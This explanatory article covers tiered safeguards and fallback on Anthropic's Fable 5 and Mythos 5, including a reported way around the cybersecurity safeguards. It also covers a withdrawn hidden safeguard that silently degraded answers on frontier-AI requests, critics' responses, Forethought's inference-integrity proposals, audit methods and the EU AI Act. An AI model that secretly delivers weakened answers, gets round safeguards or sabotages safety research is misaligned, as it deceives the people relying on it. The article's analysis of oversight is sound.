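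Outsiders can also influence what the provider does. Soon after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic suspended access to it and to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes Amazon's report of a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic maintained that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but still worked with the US government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Retraining Fable 5 would probably have taken longer and could have changed its answers on other subjects.

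### One model, several products

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, like the later 5.2 pair, are the same model with different levels of safeguards. At first, only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

A provider can also lift the safeguards in one field and keep them in another. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned three versions of the underlying model:

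| Customers | Cybersecurity safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General public | On | On |
| Approved cyber defenders | Lifted | On |
| Approved biology researchers | On | Lifted |

A provider that can switch *n* safeguards on and off separately can offer up to 2^*n* versions of a model. Fable 5 had new safeguards in four areas, which would allow 16 versions. Anthropic can therefore give approved researchers help that the public can't get, without training another model. But Anthropic also decides which professions and countries qualify.

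### Open weights and stolen weights

A provider can enforce these differences only while it runs the model. A developer who downloads open weights also controls the surrounding software and can leave out the classifiers. The publisher must therefore rely mainly on the safety training in the weights, which users can weaken with further training.

Someone who runs a model on their own machine can inspect all the software around it, and the publisher can't secretly weaken the answers later. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argues for them on similar grounds in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, where he calls for models that people can trust, modify and control.

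Someone who stole a closed model's weights could also run it without its classifiers. Anthropic acknowledges in Fable 5's system card that a sophisticated, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biology capabilities if it made a determined attempt, perhaps by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not believe such states were prioritising this.

### Testing the model and testing the product

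A test of the core model alone can give a different result from a test of the product. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on the other attempts, the average score *B* on those that fell back satisfies

84.3 = 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × *B*

so *B* is about 70. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the whole test when it worked alone. The attempts that fell back may have involved harder tasks, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse when it took over unfinished work. Separate tests of the two models couldn't distinguish these explanations.

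On other tests the safeguards make little difference. Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80% on SWE-bench Pro, also a coding test. Andon Labs, an outside tester, ran Fable 5 in a simulated vending business without triggering any fallbacks, so the results describe the core model as well as the product.

Anthropic ran its main tests for harmful behaviour, such as deception and help with misuse, on Mythos 5 without the extra safeguards. It then ran a smaller set of about 440 sessions on Fable 5 with its classifiers switched on. These sessions were designed to elicit misuse, and Opus 4.8 took over requests in more than half of the conversations. Fable 5 was less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8, which Anthropic also tested with its production classifiers.

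Testing the product better shows what a member of the public could obtain. The core model is the right thing to test when assessing the risk from stolen weights, or from an approved customer who misuses Mythos 5. Product tests also go out of date whenever the provider changes a component. For example, Anthropic ran its sessions with the classifiers it had in early June, several of which it later changed.

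Outside testers face the same problem. METR, an independent testing organisation, tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 for its ability to automate AI research, and the UK AI Security Institute tested one for behaviour such as sabotaging safety research. Neither test could show whether Anthropic would later weaken some of the released product's answers.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. In it, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at frontier model development, such as building the systems for a model's initial training or designing AI chips. According to the original wording, quoted in Interconnects, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

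Anthropic named three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the core model receives.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often added to the original ones, to change the model's behaviour.

Fable 5 would still write the answer under any of these methods. If a researcher asked for code to train a model across a thousand chips and the request fell back to Opus 4.8, she would see a notice. With the hidden safeguard, she might get slow or faulty code from Fable 5 and spend days looking for a mistake in her own work.

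Press accounts do not always describe the original safeguard correctly. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as a silent switch to a less capable model. But Anthropic had written in the system card that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model for these requests. A separate safeguard, against distillation, used a visible fallback from the start.

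Anthropic revised the card on 11 June. The main description now covers only the later, visible safeguard, although a changelog records the revision. In the section on model welfare, Anthropic confirms that the first version of the safeguard modified the model's capabilities while it ran. Early prototypes also caused repeated reasoning failures, which Anthropic does not report in the version it launched.

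### Why Anthropic restricted these requests

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up work on powerful AI systems at other companies, which might not have adequate safeguards. It acknowledged that it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but those terms do little to stop customers who are willing to break them.

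Anthropic also gave a national-security reason. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards protect the advantage of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them. One use Anthropic wanted to prevent was helping an adversary optimise its own chips.

Anthropic later said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It also said a hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. Willison quotes the statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026).

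The first part of this argument is sound, since an attacker who sees a block knows immediately that the attempt has failed. However, hiding the safeguard makes each false positive worse. A researcher who gets a secretly weakened answer may rely on it, and has no reason to rephrase the request, appeal or use another product, as they could after seeing a fallback. Anthropic would also receive fewer complaints about false positives, which would make its estimate of their number harder to check.

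### What the critics objected to

Researchers objected both to the restriction and to hiding it. Lambert focused on the hiding. He considered Anthropic's visible biology and cybersecurity safeguards frustrating but legitimate, and asked why it didn't use a visible classifier for AI research too. He wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". He also saw the policy as a way for Anthropic to protect its market position.

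Other critics objected to who would benefit. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI. He pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. He thought AI would therefore keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. He proposed instead that the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could.

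Howard's objection is strong if Anthropic's only aim is to slow AI development, because Anthropic's own work also speeds it up. The objection is weaker if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, since shifting progress towards a more careful company could reduce the risk. Outsiders have reason to be cautious about the claim that Anthropic is more careful when Anthropic makes it about itself and profits from the restriction.

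Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the restriction could also hold back people who build AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said the safeguard would not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. Both could be right, since a safeguard that affects little of this work overall could still affect much of it in a small field.

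Dean Ball, a former White House technology policy adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" had done wider damage. He told his followers that it strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies.

### The apology and the visible version

Anthropic reversed the decision within about two days. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal.

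Anthropic warned that the visible version would be easier to work around, so the classifiers would have to flag more harmless requests until Anthropic improved them. The change helped researchers who would otherwise have unknowingly received weakened answers, but it probably caused extra fallbacks for others.

Critics disagreed on whether this was enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the restriction was legitimate but hiding it was a serious mistake, which Anthropic fixed. Willison welcomed the visible fallback but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. Lambert credited Anthropic with making the change quickly but still thought it had broken users' trust.

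Anthropic has kept the restriction. The help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 now lists a narrow set of tasks that trigger it, including work on certain non-standard chips. Anthropic also mentions a classifier for frontier model development on its help page for Opus 5.

### Forethought's case for inference integrity

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the episode exposed a gap in how AI companies make promises. It starts from Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and is separate from the constitutions Anthropic uses to train classifiers. Under Claude's Constitution, Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is failing to, and should not secretly give a worse answer.

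The hidden safeguard could make the product do that without any change to how Anthropic trained the model. Forethought concludes that promises about training are not enough, because the provider can change a model's behaviour at inference time, when it is answering users. It therefore wants guarantees about what the whole system does then.

Forethought is more concerned about what a company could do with the same methods than about the Fable 5 safeguard. A provider could use them to make a model trained to be impartial favour a company or government on certain subjects. It could apply the change only to members of one political party, or to a single person, and remove it soon afterwards. Governments could also press companies to do this, as they have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. Forethought presents these as possibilities, without evidence that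 any company has done them.

It proposes that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. Employees could then report violations. It also suggests a "system spec", a published description of how the whole product should behave. A company could instead declare that its existing document covers the product as well as the model.

A pledge against undisclosed interventions would not by itself have ruled out Anthropic's original safeguard, because Anthropic had disclosed it in the system card. Forethought therefore adds that disclosures must be prominent. The pledge would also need to define "alter" carefully, because memory features and system prompts change answers for particular users too, usually to help them. A workable pledge could require companies to disclose every type of intervention but let them keep classifier thresholds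 secret.

### Can anyone check?

Users can read at least part of what a product remembers about them, but no similar page shows them which classifiers or other interventions affected an answer. A label naming the model that answered helps users notice a fallback to another model. It would not have revealed Anthropic's original safeguard, because Fable 5 itself wrote the weakened answer and a "Fable 5" label would have been accurate.

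Outside testers could try to detect a hidden intervention by looking for a drop in quality. Suppose a model normally completes 80% of a certain kind of task and the intervention lowers this to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 80 tasks with the intervention and 80 without it. They would also need a version of the model that they knew was unaffected. Mythos 5 might have filled this role for Fable 5, but few people had access to it.

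A targeted intervention is much harder to find. If a provider weakened answers for 1 account in 10,000, testers with 100 randomly chosen accounts would have only about a 1% chance of including an affected one:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

An independent auditor inside the company could do better by reading the software and checking when it changes a prompt or the model's activations. The auditor could also rerun a sample of stored requests with each intervention switched off. Anthropic already stores traffic for 30 days, which could be used for this kind of audit. But someone would have to read private conversations, and the auditor would have to trust that the company had supplied complete records.

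Special hardware could reduce the need for trust. Some chips can sign a digital fingerprint of the software and weights they have loaded, a process called attestation. If an auditor had approved that fingerprint, a user could check that the same software and weights were running. The signature would show only that they were unchanged, so the auditor would still have to look for hidden conditions in the code. The signature also wouldn't cover a component on another machine that rewrote the prompt before it reached the chip.

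Forethought wants third-party verification eventually but does not specify a method. It calls the protection that voluntary pledges offer "rather weak". Whistleblowing could make a pledge more credible, but only if employees know about the intervention, and a small team could keep a targeted change secret from most of its colleagues.

### Models and systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and AI systems. Its 2024 text defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Fable 5's core model therefore appears to be a general-purpose model, while the Claude app is a system built on it.

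A company that builds a product on its own model has duties for both the model and the product. A developer who builds a separate product through the API is normally responsible for that system, while the model's provider remains responsible for the model. Anthropic names its Irish company as the provider of its general-purpose models in the European Economic Area.

The Act has no category for auxiliary models, so each one has to fit the general definitions:

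| Auxiliary component | Probable status |
|---|---|
| A second call to the core model | Part of the system, using a model the Act already covers |
| A separate general model that writes summaries | A general-purpose model in its own right |
| An activation probe | Part of the system, and too narrow to be a general-purpose model |
| A large language model fine-tuned as a classifier | Unclear |

The Act is unclear on whether the large classifier counts as a general model. Its introductory text treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if their developers trained them on large amounts of data through self-supervision, which includes learning to predict the next token. But the Act also requires a general model to perform many different tasks competently, and a classifier that can only judge whether a conversation is harmful does not. The Act does not specify how much fine-tuning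 would take such a model out of the category.

The Act could affect companies that supply safety classifiers to others. For high-risk systems, such as some recruitment software, it requires the system's provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The publisher of a large open guard model may therefore be unable to tell from the Act alone whether it is exempt.

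Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties under the EU's AI Act. They must test the models and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act does not require them to do this within the model's weights, so external classifiers can plausibly count towards it. If the EU's AI Office asks, providers must also give it technical documentation, including a description of how the software components fit together where applicable. A regulator could therefore learn about a hidden safeguard from documents that users have no right to see.

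The Act entitles users to much less information. Its rule for chatbots requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It does not require them to name the model that wrote an answer or to report that a safeguard weakened it. Developers who build on a general-purpose model are entitled to more, because its provider must give them enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A safeguard that the provider never disclosed might breach that duty. Anthropic had described its safeguard in the system card, so the Act alone probably wouldn't have prevented its use.
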